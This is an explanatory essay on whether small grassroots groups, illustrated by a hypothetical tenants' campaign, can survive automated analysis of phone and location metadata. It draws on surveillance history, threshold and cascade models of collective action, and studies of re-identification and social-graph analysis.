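# Can grassroots civic organising survive automated analysis of communications metadata?

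## Metadata, small civic groups and what survival means

Communications metadata is data about who contacted whom, when, for how long, from where and on which device, but not what they said or wrote. Anyone who organises with a phone produces metadata, and software can now sort it cheaply for whole populations. The question is whether small civic groups can still organise when the pattern of their contacts is so easy to read.

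In a hypothetical building, a dozen tenants want to fight a rent increase. Three of them talk on the stairs, one starts a group chat, and they meet on Tuesday evenings in a ground-floor flat. After a month they have a list of demands and a date for handing it to the landlord.

Phone companies have a record of every ordinary call and text. A call record typically holds the two numbers and the call's date, time and duration, according to the *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government watchdog. In July 2024, AT&T announced that intruders had obtained call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers for six months of 2022 (AT&T, 2024). The files listed the numbers each customer's phone had interacted with and, for some records, the cell sites involved. They contained no names, but the company acknowledged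 that free online tools can often find the name behind a number, as PBS reported in *AT&T says data of nearly all customers downloaded*. Linking a nameless record to a particular person is called re-identification.

If the group chat uses end-to-end encryption, only the members' devices can decrypt the messages, and the company that runs the service cannot read them. Its servers still have to deliver the messages, so they handle information about which accounts are writing to which others, and when. Apps differ a good deal in how much of this information their operators can see and how much they keep. The shared document of demands and the online sign-up form also leave account names, log-in times and internet addresses with the platforms that host them.

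Data brokers are companies that buy, combine and sell personal data. None of the twelve tenants has knowingly dealt with one. The methods of one broker, Mobilewalla, are on record because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against it. According to the FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024), published in the Federal Register, the company bought locations and phone numbers from other brokers and gathered more data from advertising auctions, but collected nothing directly from the people it tracked. In these auctions, an app with advertising space to fill sends details about the phone to potential advertisers, who bid in a fraction of a second. Mobilewalla bid and kept the details. MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* reports that such auctions supplied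 60% of its location data between 2018 and June 2020. The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleged that the company had tried to track union organisers. The alleged method, quoted by MediaPost, was to set a "geofence", or virtual boundary, around a workplace and see where the organisers' phones went next.

Ad-based location data (locations that apps and advertising auctions collect and brokers sell) would reveal little about the tenants' Tuesday meetings. All twelve tenants live in the building, and a phone at a meeting in flat 2 looks much like a phone at home in flat 9. If they met in a church hall across town, the data would show twelve phones from one address at rest in the same hall every Tuesday at seven. That would be a conspicuous case of co-location, meaning two or more devices recorded at the same place and time. Two other brokers, Gravy Analytics and Venntel, used such inferences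 to sell their data, with the marketing slogan "Where we go is who we are," which the FTC quoted in its complaint against them.

Combining the data from the calls, the chat and the hall produces a social graph, a map of people and the links between them. Twelve people form 66 possible pairs. Nearly all of the tenants' pairs are in contact, and those links appeared within a month, whereas in most sets of twelve phone users picked at random, few or none of the pairs would ever be in contact. An analyst could guess from this pattern that something had started, without seeing the content of any call or message.

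### What sets small groups apart

A large union or national charity also leaves records, but it has lawyers, paid staff and a security budget, and losing one member barely affects it. The tenants' group has no money for a lawyer or spare phones, and its volunteers can drop out without losing anything themselves. If one leaves, the group loses a twelfth of its members, and perhaps the only one who gets on with the third-floor residents. People joined because a neighbour they liked asked them to, so the group depends far more on personal trust than on rules or contracts.

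They are also too small to give their members much anonymity. Privacy engineers use the term "anonymity set" for the people who could have done something, as far as an observer can tell. If someone on a march of ten thousand rings a newspaper, an observer who knows only that a marcher made the call has ten thousand candidates, while the landlord has only twelve if one of the tenants makes the call.

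Small groups also have advantages. People who live on the same staircase can plan a good deal by knocking on doors, which leaves no record. They can disband and start again under another name, and few agencies have a reason to look at them. Much of the dispute is about whether that last advantage still holds when automated analysis means that looking takes almost no effort.

### A test of survival

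"Survival" is vague, and changing its meaning makes it easy to find evidence for either answer, so it needs to be defined more precisely through five questions.

- Can the group form at all?
- Can it recruit strangers, as opposed to friends of its founders?
- Can the members coordinate, which means agreeing on a plan and turning up for it?
- Can they keep trusting one another?
- If one member is exposed, can the others carry on?

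The answers to the five questions can differ. A group of twelve old friends might do well on four of them and never gain a new member. Evidence also tends to bear on one question at a time. For example, a count of people at a demonstration is evidence about coordination, but it is little help in predicting whether anyone will volunteer for the committee next year.

A group can survive without achieving its aims. Tenants who lose the rent campaign and meet again the following winter have survived. A group can also survive losing all of its associational privacy, which is the ability to belong to a group and meet its members without the state or others learning of it. Many groups choose to do without that privacy and print their organisers' names on every leaflet.

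Some historical evidence supports this. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the report of a US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, records that the FBI investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People for over twenty-five years and the Socialist Workers Party for more than thirty. Both survived. But they were national organisations, so their survival is weak evidence that a group of a dozen tenants could do the same. A small group that gave up within a couple of months would probably not appear in the histories.

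### Four kinds of harm

Analysis of metadata can hurt a group in four ways, and each bears on different parts of the test.

Metadata analysis can identify a group's members. A landlord who learns which twelve households are involved knows whom to approach, and a member whose name comes out may stop attending. This matters most for the last question, whether the group continues after an exposure. The FTC evidently took the risk seriously, since its proposed settlement with Mobilewalla bars the company from selling sensitive location data from labour union offices and political gatherings.

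Analysis can also help someone anticipate a group's plans and disrupt its coordination. A burst of calls late on a Thursday suggests an action on Friday, and whoever notices it can lock the lobby before the group arrives. According to the Church Committee, FBI agents in the late 1960s had instructions to use false notices telling student demonstrators that their events were cancelled. This tactic depends on knowing beforehand what the event is and who expects to attend.

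Deterrence works differently, because people need only believe that analysis might happen. A chilling effect is a change in lawful behaviour caused by the fear of being watched or punished. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board expected bulk collection of phone records to have this effect. It predicted that people with lawful reasons to keep their contacts from the government would have to give up some activities, cut them back, or pay for ways to hide them. The Board based this forecast on reasoning about incentives, and reported no sign that officials were using the records to harass anyone. If the forecast is right, recruitment would suffer first, since a stranger has the least reason to take a risk for the group.

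The remaining harm is punishment, which can mean arrest but for most civic groups is more likely to mean a lease that isn't renewed or an unsuccessful job application. The FBI's former intelligence chief told the Church Committee that the bureau opened files on thousands of students so that the information would be available if they ever applied for government work. The tax authorities also began investigations based on political criteria. An agency usually has to identify members before it can punish them, but it can also know every member's name for years and do nothing. Evidence that metadata reveals who belongs to a group therefore doesn't prove that members are punished for belonging, let alone that the group collapses.

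In these historical cases, people in power learned about groups mostly from informants, opened letters and wiretaps, not from metadata. The cases show what they did with that knowledge, but not how well metadata alone can supply it.

### When watching took people

The best-documented baseline is CONUS Intel, the US Army's domestic intelligence programme during the Vietnam War (CONUS stands for "continental United States"). According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the programme used about 1,500 agents to monitor and infiltrate civil rights, anti-war and women's groups, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans.

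Both numbers are rough. The first comes from Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain who exposed the programme in a magazine article in January 1970. History News Network's *US Army spying is drawing attention to the scandals of the past* quotes his figure of over 1,500 plainclothes agents in 300 offices, while the reference entry *Surveillance, Domestic* gives "more than 1,000". The second number is the Church Committee's estimate of the files created between the mid-1960s and 1971. Taken at face value, the two figures work out at around 67 files per agent over several years, not counting clerks.

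The work was slow because somebody had to sit through each meeting and write it up. One account by former agents, held in the CIA's public reading room, describes dossiers on about 800 organisations and individuals, compiled from agents' reports, other agencies' paperwork and photographs taken by agents posing as journalists.

The operation also used computers. *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), a staff study of the surviving files by the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, reports that a computer at Fort Hood in Texas held entries on roughly 2,050 organisations, and another at Fort Holabird in Maryland had biographical data on almost 4,000 people. One print-out from October 1969 listed 177 expected protests and other events. The machines stored and indexed reports that people had already written. They were not easy to use, and the Army's own computer specialist could not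 explain the coding of the Fort Holabird system when the Senate staff asked about it.

The expense of surveillance also protected small groups less than one might suppose. The Church Committee found that the Army sent agents to a Halloween party for primary-school children in Washington because a local "dissident" might be there, monitored protests by welfare mothers in Milwaukee, and infiltrated a coalition of church youth groups in Colorado. *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (Baskir, 1974), written by the chief counsel of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, recounts reports that some 800 people were targets in Illinois alone. But the Army had no way to make use of all this material. In a remark the subcommittee preserved, the Army's General Counsel said of the files, "They were the most worthless damn things I ..." In 1970, the difficulty of sorting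 and understanding the material limited surveillance at least as much as the difficulty of gathering it. Sorting and understanding is also the step whose cost has since fallen furthest, most recently with language models (AI systems trained on text that can read unstructured material and draw inferences from it).

The programme had many employees who could talk about it. Pyle drew on conversations with members of Army intelligence. Baskir describes how a former sergeant, John O'Brien, saw a television documentary about the affair in December 1970 and wrote to the senators featured in it, giving them far more detail than they had known. By then the Army had issued repeated denials. The courts were less help to the people in the files. In Laird v. Tatum (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the programme for lack of standing. If software does the reading, fewer insiders know what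 is going on, although a single insider was enough for the next major disclosure.

### The phone records of 2013

That disclosure came on 5 June 2013, when the Guardian published a secret court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). It required the phone company Verizon to hand over records of all its customers' calls "on an ongoing, daily basis" for three months, whether or not anyone suspected them of anything. The story, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Guardian US* (2014), reported that the order covered numbers, times and durations but not what people said. Just Security notes that most arguments about surveillance had until then concerned access to content. Now the public had to consider what a government could learn just from records of every call in the country. The technique at issue was contact chaining, which the Privacy and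 Civil Liberties Oversight Board described the following year. An analyst began with one number suspected of a link to terrorism, retrieved every number in contact with it (the first "hop"), and then repeated the step twice, each time from the numbers just found. If each phone had 40 contacts and no two phones shared any, three hops would take in about 65,000 numbers. If the analyst had started with one of the tenants, the first hop would have found the other eleven, and the second many of the people they might hope to recruit.

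The Board concluded that the programme had been of minimal value against terrorism, and could not identify a single threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to an investigation. This poor record at finding unknown plotters is limited reassurance for a civic group, because the Board found that the records had been useful mainly for supplying leads about the contacts of people whom investigators already knew. A tenants' group that prints a name on its leaflet gives any observer such a person to start from. Congress later curbed the programme and then ended it, but according to Just Security, federal agencies now buy records of Americans' movements and associations from data brokers on a far greater scale.

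## Models of collective action under surveillance

If the landlord obtained all of the tenants' call and location records, the effect on the group would depend on how its members decide whether to take part, and on how far each of them waits to see what the others do. Social scientists have modelled such decisions mathematically since the 1970s. The models show what would have to be true for surveillance to stop people organising, but they are not evidence that it does.

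*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, presents one of the simplest models of collective action. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. At that number, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example is a riot, in which the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but the model also covers strikes, voting and walking out of boring lectures.

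In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99, one person at each number, the person with threshold 0 acts alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still acts, but nobody is willing to be second. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. If every threshold in the first crowd rises by just one, nobody acts, because nobody is willing to go first.

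Some of this fragility comes from the neatness of the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, because a person who is occasionally braver than usual can fill one.

### Fear and targeting

Surveillance could enter the model in two ways. It could create general fear that raises everyone's threshold, as might happen after news that the police buy location data. It could also be used to target and remove the first movers, which requires knowing who they are.

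Granovetter's model allows for thresholds below zero, which belong to people so committed that they would still act alone if acting became somewhat harder or riskier. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from −5 to 94, one at each value, six would act without anyone else. If fear raises every threshold by five, the whole crowd still joins. If it raises them by six, nobody does. A survey taken after a five-point increase would therefore show that everyone was more frightened, even though turnout had not changed.

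If police arrest the six most committed people in advance, none of the other 94 join. If they arrest six people at random, about 81 of the remaining 94 still join on average, because participation keeps spreading past the first five missing people and stops only at the sixth, who is usually among the less committed. Knowing whom to arrest therefore keeps about 81 more people from joining. Metadata provides some of that knowledge, but not reliably. Call records identify people with many contacts, who are not necessarily the most committed, since the tenant who makes the most calls may only be arranging babysitting.

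### Hidden preferences and public signals

The economist Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) starts from the fact that people often hide what they think of their government, which Kuran calls preference falsification. People weigh the rewards of voicing a safe opinion against the discomfort of voicing one they don't hold, and opposition becomes safer as more people seem to share it. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody opposes the government publicly and this is stable, but if people came to expect opposition from more than 20% of the population, everyone would switch to opposing it. Discontent alone is not enough to produce public opposition. In another example, a fifth of the population privately agrees with the opposition completely, but nobody says so publicly.

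This would explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977 a CIA study found Iran to be an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah was in exile. According to Kuran, even the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had privately doubted it would succeed.

In Kuran's account, silence misleads both the government and citizens. The political scientist Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), distinguishes a "horizontal" information problem, in which citizens don't know one another's views, from a "vertical" one, in which the ruler doesn't know theirs. Surveillance that shows the state, but not citizens, who is in contact with whom would reduce only the vertical problem. Kuran's reasoning implies that the state would then be surprised less often and could make concessions or arrests early, while each citizen would still see a silent public and feel alone. This prediction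 depends on people's contacts being a good guide to their opinions.

Surveillance might also make the horizontal problem worse. People who hide their views in public usually find allies by dropping hints in private. *The Informational Dynamics of Regime Change* simulates these conversations. In the model, someone talking to a stranger raises the subject only if an uprising seems likely enough to make asking worthwhile, and the stranger may not answer truthfully. If both know that their contact leaves a record, asking is riskier, so fewer people should ask and discontent should stay hidden for longer. Tenants can still sound one another out on the stairs, but people in different towns have fewer ways to do so without leaving a record.

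Susanne Lohmann, another political scientist, treats protest as a source of information. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) analyses 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, East Germany, between 1989 and 1991. In Lohmann's account, people knew their own bad experiences of the regime but not how typical these were until they saw how many others turned out. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November 1989, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. The demonstrations then dwindled as they revealed less new information.

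Citizens and the state see a march at the same time, but only those with the phone records can see a build-up of calls. On Lohmann's account, metadata should therefore be most useful to a state before the first visible event. Officials who notice a build-up have good reason to prevent the first march quietly, because citizens would also learn from arrests in the street.

Both theories are hard to test. The writer Tom Slee objects in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) that, before an uprising, a nation of people hiding their preferences looks the same as a nation of contented people. An analyst trying to infer discontent from contact records faces a similar problem.

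### A model of self-censorship

Granovetter's people either act or don't. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, let people choose how much dissent to express, from none up to the amount they would like. Each person also has a level of boldness, which measures how much they care about acting as they wish compared with avoiding punishment. The authority chooses its tolerance (the level of dissent it leaves alone), its surveillance and the severity of its punishments. Louder dissent is easier to notice. A person's payoff is

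boldness × (1 − desired dissent + expressed dissent) − punishment,

and if surveillance is *v* and expressed dissent is *a*, the chance that the authority observes the act is *v* + (1 − *v*)*a*.

Suppose tolerance is 0.2, surveillance is 0.5, and any observed dissent above the tolerance level brings a fixed punishment of 1. For someone with boldness 3 and desired dissent 0.5, speaking freely yields 3 minus an expected punishment of 0.75, or 2.25. Limiting dissent to 0.2 avoids punishment but yields only 2.1, so this person defies the authority. If surveillance rises to 1, punishment is certain, the payoff from speaking freely falls to 2, and the same person self-censors. An equally bold person whose desired dissent is 0.8 would speak freely in either case.

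When punishment is fixed, more surveillance silences people with moderate grievances before it silences those with the strongest. When punishment instead grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, people with moderate grievances voice them in full, because small offences often go unnoticed and are punished lightly when detected. Those with the strongest grievances hold part of them back.

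The paper proves that an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, observing everything, and threatening a punishment harsh enough to deter even the boldest people. It then never has to punish anybody. A real government would not know how harsh the punishment had to be, so the researchers also simulated one that adjusts its policy a little at a time and keeps the changes that leave it better off. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first relaxed until it allowed all dissent, then gradually tightened. People expressed a little less dissent at each step, and by round 5,000 dissent had almost disappeared. A round represents days to weeks, so this would take more than thirteen years. In bolder populations, the authority often settled on tolerating nearly everything, because punishing so many people early on was too great a burden.

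These results rest on strong assumptions. The authority loses from both dissent and punishing people, but surveillance is free. Free surveillance would have been a badly wrong assumption for the Army's 1,500 agents in the 1960s, but it is closer to the truth for software. The results also assume that people know or can estimate what the authority will do, believe its threats, and decide separately, without making agreements. This last assumption is a serious limitation here because a tenants' group is an agreement to act together.

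In a preliminary extension of their model, Daymude and colleagues let people drift towards the average of their neighbours in a social network. This almost always made the strongest dissidents more timid, except when they were far better connected than everyone else. The organisers of a small civic group are often its best-connected members, so the exception may apply to them, but their connections also make them conspicuous in a social graph.

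The model has not been properly tested. The Santa Fe Institute, where Forrest has a post, acknowledges that the researchers lack suitable data, because there is no way to predict what people would have done without the authority. Instead, they offer examples that fit the model's predictions, which is much weaker support.

### Targeted repression and backlash

A ruler who can't tell radical opponents from moderate ones could repress everybody, but that provokes anger and damages the economy. Xu argues that stable dictatorships therefore tend to buy off the moderates with benefits that everyone receives, such as welfare and public services, so that the radicals have nobody to organise. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than providing those benefits. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more arrests and fewer benefits, and Xu reports this pattern in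 Chinese counties.

The theory is about dictatorships, but the landlord faces a similar choice. A landlord who does not know who leads the campaign might offer the whole building a smaller rent increase. If call records identify the leader, refusing to renew that person's lease may be enough to end the campaign. Even residents who never joined would then miss out on the smaller increase.

Opponents of the government also benefit from better communications. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) includes this benefit in a game-theoretic model and concludes that new technology may still strengthen authoritarian control when governments can repress preventively.

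Repression can also backfire by angering bystanders or persuading moderates that the radicals were right about the government. In the threshold model, a little anger might be enough. After the police arrest the six most committed people in the crowd described above, the remaining thresholds run from 1 to 94 and nobody acts. If the arrests also lower each of those thresholds by one, all 94 people join. Siegel, in *When Does Repression Work?*, modelled fear and anger in social networks and found that the strength of both effects depends critically on the network's structure.

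Some historical evidence suggests that surveillance itself can provoke backlash. In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) used declassified files from communist Poland and found that communities exposed to secret police officers were more likely to organize protests, though they engaged in less sabotage. Those officers were physically present, whereas Xu (2023) argues that digital surveillance is less intrusive, so that it suppresses political participation and can spread without much resistance. If so, the Polish result may be a poor guide to the effects of metadata analysis, because people whose records are searched in a database have no particular officer to resent.

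Governments can also make repression hard to see. Xu notes that they have an incentive to do so, and cites Christopher Sullivan's research on Guatemala, where repressing clandestine organising could destroy opposition groups but repressing open protest led to more dissent. *Disguised Repression* (Pan, Xu and Xu, 2024), whose main analyses Wu has replicated, examines the tactic of charging opponents with non-political crimes to avoid a backlash. Metadata is well suited to this kind of repression because it can expose a group that has not yet done anything in public. Backlash therefore seems a weak protection for such groups, unless somebody reveals what happened to them.

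Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, an uninformed government watches its citizens partly to learn how satisfied they are. Citizens with access to public information may then protest more, because they know the government will notice, and the expected level of repression falls. This seems more plausible for a group that wants officials to hear its complaint than for one whose members could lose their homes.

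### Groups of ten or fifty

Most of these models describe crowds or whole populations rather than small groups. Granovetter considers a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%. If 100 of them gather at random, there is a 37% chance that nobody is willing to act first. By the same arithmetic, the chance is 61% for 50 people and 90% for 10. Small groups would seldom start if their members met at random. They start because a founder asks people who are likely to agree, so cascade models fit the later recruitment of strangers better than the group's formation.

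Friendship also affects whether people join. In one of Granovetter's examples, a person will join once half the crowd has. Only 48 of 100 people have joined, but they include 15 of this person's 20 friends. If friends count double, the apparent share is 52.5% and the person joins. Friendships can also hold people back. When Granovetter added them to the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common result was that one person acted and nobody followed.

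Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, gives an example of ten people who succeed if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to each of them whether or not they helped, and each has a private cost of taking part, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. People take part if their cost is lower than the chance that their own participation decides the result. Three sets of expectations are self-fulfilling, in which each person takes part with probability zero, about 3.6% or about 28%. The group then succeeds with probability zero, about 0.5% or about 57% respectively, so its chance of success depends on what its members expect of one another.

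Suppose surveillance adds the same expected penalty for everyone who takes part. As the penalty rises, the best outcome gradually worsens, with each person's probability of taking part falling from 28% to about 17%. Once the penalty exceeds roughly 0.11, a ninth of the value of success, the only stable outcome is that nobody takes part.

But these ten people can't make promises. Suppose three of them are old friends who trust one another's word and expect no help from anybody else. Each knows the plan will fail if even one of them stays at home, so even with the penalty, each will turn up unless their private cost is above about 0.89. Surveillance that would end cooperation among near-strangers barely affects these three. An informer who made them doubt one another might do more damage than the penalty.

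Slee makes the related criticism that modellers of cascades in general tend to leave out trust, identity and organisation because these are hard to express in their models. He also doubts the assumption of safety in numbers, pointing out that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered. The assumption is weaker still for a dozen tenants, since a thirteenth member would do little to hide the other twelve.

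A group of fifty contains 1,225 possible pairs, too many for everyone to know everyone well, so it will probably consist of several circles of friends with a few people connecting them. Promises can hold each circle together, but the whole group depends on the connectors, who are easy to identify from contact records.

### Where the predictions differ

If surveillance works mainly through fear, news of it should change behaviour even where nobody uses the data, and people who haven't heard the news should carry on as before. If it works mainly through targeting, secret analysis could break up a group whose members suspect nothing. Arrests, evictions or dismissals of organisers before their group has done anything in public would be evidence of targeting.

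The models also disagree about who falls silent. In Daymude and colleagues' model with fixed punishments, people with moderate grievances fall silent while the most aggrieved keep speaking. Xu expects the state to remove the most committed opponents, which would leave moderates free but without leaders. Theories of backlash predict that moderates will join protests after a visible crackdown, whereas models based on fear predict a smaller turnout. Comparing repression with turnout may not settle this, because in the simulations of *How social networks affect the repression-dissent puzzle*, stronger repression sometimes coincided with larger protests in the sampled data, even though repression could only make protests smaller.

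For small groups, the models differ mainly in which ones they predict will last. If cascades matter most, two similar groups could fare very differently because of one person's willingness to take a risk. If commitment matters most, survival should depend on how well the members knew one another before the surveillance began, and groups of old friends should keep meeting long after strangers have stopped joining.

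## Experiments on what contact and location records reveal

A landlord who wanted to break up a tenants' group by removing its connectors would first have to find them. Researchers have tested how far call and location records make it possible to find such people, using data from volunteers' phones, phone company records with names removed and, more recently, data sold by brokers.

The experiments cover three tasks. The first is singling out a record, which means finding the one phone in a data set that fits what an observer already knows, such as that somebody was at the church hall on Tuesday evening and at the hospital on Wednesday morning. The second is naming the phone's owner. The record may have no name on it, so this takes outside information, such as a directory. The third is inferring the owner's role or purpose, such as whether they were at the hall to chair the tenants' group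 or to clean. The highest success rates come from experiments on singling out records, and readers can easily mistake them for success rates at finding names or roles.

### Building a social graph from membership lists

*Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere* (Healy, 2013) builds a social graph without any record of who contacted whom. The sociologist Kieran Healy posted this parody four days after the Guardian published the Verizon order. Its narrator, a clerk of the British Crown in 1772, looks for rebels in Boston using only a historian's list of 254 people and which of seven organisations each belonged to.

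The method comes from another sociologist, Ron Breiger, and works the same way for four people and three groups. A 1 means the person belongs to the group.

| | Tenants' group | Food bank | Parents' association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To count the groups that two people share, multiply their rows entry by entry and add up the results. For Ana and Ben this gives 1×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2, and for Ana and Carla 1×0 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 1. If the table is called A, doing this for every pair amounts to multiplying A by its transpose, which is the same table turned on its side so that the people become the columns. The product is a table of people by people:

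| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 1 | 0 |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

This is a social graph, with a link wherever the number is above zero. Multiplying in the opposite order links the groups instead. The food bank shares two members with the tenants' group and one with the parents' association, while the tenants' group and the parents' association have no members in common.

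Centrality scores measure how important each person's position in the graph is. Healy mainly uses betweenness, which is roughly the number of shortest paths between other people that pass through a given person. Ana and Ben have a direct link, but each can reach Dev only through Carla, so Carla scores 2 and everyone else scores 0. Counting groups or shared memberships would not have singled out Carla, because Ana, Ben and Carla each belong to two groups and have three shared memberships in total.

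Paul Revere, the silversmith who later rode out to warn of approaching British troops, has the highest score in the Boston data. He scores 3,839, compared with 2,185 for Thomas Urann and 1,817 for Joseph Warren.

The result is striking partly because readers already know who Revere was. An official in 1772 would have had almost as much reason to investigate Urann, whom few people now remember. Samuel Adams, one of the best-known leaders of the resistance, belonged to four of the seven organisations but is not among the top scorers Healy prints for any of the three measures. The result also depended heavily on the historian having chosen seven organisations that mattered. A list of everything the tenants belong to would include a gym and a choir, and sharing a gym is weak evidence that two people have ever spoken.

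The columns could be group chats or evenings at a church hall instead of organisations. Location data could fill in the table for the evenings.

### Phone numbers and their owners

Call records link people directly, so an analyst does not need to guess these links from shared groups. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell of Stanford University published the best-known experiment on such records in 2016. More than 800 volunteers installed an app that copied their phones' call and text logs, which gave the researchers records of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts, but not their content (Stanford News, *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information*, 2016).

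President Obama had defended the NSA's phone-records programme by pointing out that its database held no names. Mutchler (2013), in *MetaPhone*, an early report on the Stanford project, tested how much protection this gave. The researchers picked 5,000 numbers at random from the volunteers' logs and looked them up in three free directories, Yelp, Google Places and Facebook, which supplied a name for 27% of them. They then searched Google for each of 100 numbers and, in under an hour, identified the person or business behind 60. Adding the directories raised the total to 73, and adding Intelius, a cheap people-search service, raised it to 91. The project's final paper put the share at 82%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016).

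These figures cover both private individuals and businesses. Businesses want people to find their numbers, so the rate for private mobiles alone may well be lower. But landlords and police seldom have trouble identifying a number's owner, because a landlord probably already has every tenant's number on file and a police force can ask the phone company for a subscriber's name.

Call records can also link people who have no real connection. Under the rules at the time, an NSA analyst could examine the records of anyone within two hops of a suspect, which the Stanford team estimated to be about 25,000 people. Boing Boing (2016) attributes this reach largely to numbers that many people call. If a suspect rings a popular customer-service line, everyone else who has rung it is two hops away. According to Chicago Policy Review, the 25,000 estimate excludes national hubs of this kind, so local ones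 presumably matter too.

In the tenants' building, the local hub might be the landlord's repairs line, which every household rings, including those that want nothing to do with the campaign. An analyst has to remove such numbers before learning anything useful from the graph, and needs some knowledge of the place to do so.

### Location traces

Phone companies also know which antenna handled each call, and so roughly where the caller was. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of such records for 1.5 million people, with times accurate to the hour and locations to the nearest antenna. Four points from a person's trace, each a time and a place, were enough to single out 95% of people. Blurring the data helped little. Uniqueness fell only as the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths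 as many people unique.

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that such results came from data sets that were too small. Far more people might share the same four points in a country's worth of records, and he estimated that only about 1% of people would be unique among some 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this objection in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, using three months of records from a million people. Four points singled out 98% of them, three points 93% and two points 69%.

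Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested El Emam's method on data where they knew the answer. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the real figure was about 70%. The method underestimates because it assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate. For 60 million people, Farzanehfar and colleagues estimate that four points would single out 93%. That estimate depends on a statistical model. The lowest value they could prove, given their assumptions, is 22% with four points and 87% with five.

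The share also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of people in Shenzhen, China, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. Only 37% of mobile users there were frequent callers, compared with 80% in the United States, and people who seldom use their phones leave fewer points to match.

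In all of these tests, the known points are random moments from one person's life, which are much more distinctive than four meetings of a group. If twelve phones were in the church hall on each of the last four Tuesdays, an observer who knows about those evenings can narrow the search to twelve phones but no further. Adding the tenants' home address does not help, because they all live in the same building, but adding one tenant's location at work on a single weekday morning probably would.

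More recent evidence comes from location data collected through online advertising. In August 2026 the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom organisation, described several European investigations of such data in *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk*. Brokers had given the data away as free samples. According to CPJ, Nicolas Baudoux of the Belgian newspaper L'Echo obtained two weeks of 2025 location data for about a million devices, and the reporters identified people in it, including one of his colleagues. Ingo Dachwitz, a German journalist who covers the industry, found personal data in a similar sample after letting a weather app use the phone's location. A third sample showed the home and habits of Basma Mostafa, an Egyptian journalist in exile in Berlin, who fears that the Egyptian authorities may have used such data but has no proof.

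Records of this kind carry an advertising ID, a code that an app or phone company assigns to a device, instead of a name. It is often possible to identify the owner from where the phone is at night and during working hours. The CPJ reporters did this with real commercial data, which the earlier studies did not attempt. But CPJ gives no success rate, and the reporters could recognise themselves and colleagues because they already knew where those people lived and worked, an advantage that a landlord would also have over a stranger. Joseph Cox, a journalist who has covered the trade for years, told CPJ that purchased data sometimes "isn't that good" and needs cleaning before use. Companies now sell tools for searching it, such as Penlink's Webloc.

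An observer who already knows a phone's advertising ID can track the phone without a data broker. In an experiment published in 2017, researchers at the University of Washington bought advertisements aimed at a single phone in a chosen place. When the owner opened an app that showed such advertisements near that place, the advertisement appeared and the researchers could tell that the phone was there. One of them, Paul Vines, told CPJ in late 2025 that the basis of the method had not fundamentally changed.

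### Repeated meetings

For a civic group, the most worrying use of location data is probably to find the people who keep turning up together. A simple calculation shows why repetition is so informative. Suppose that a data set covers 1,000,000 devices and that 2,000 of them are near each of the group's meetings. Any given device then has a 1 in 500 chance of being near a particular meeting. If devices move independently of one another, the number that chance alone would put near two meetings is

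1,000,000 × (1/500)² = 4,

and the number near three is 1,000,000 × (1/500)³ = 0.008. An analyst who knows when and where three meetings took place, and finds twelve phones near all of them, could be almost certain that these were not coincidences.

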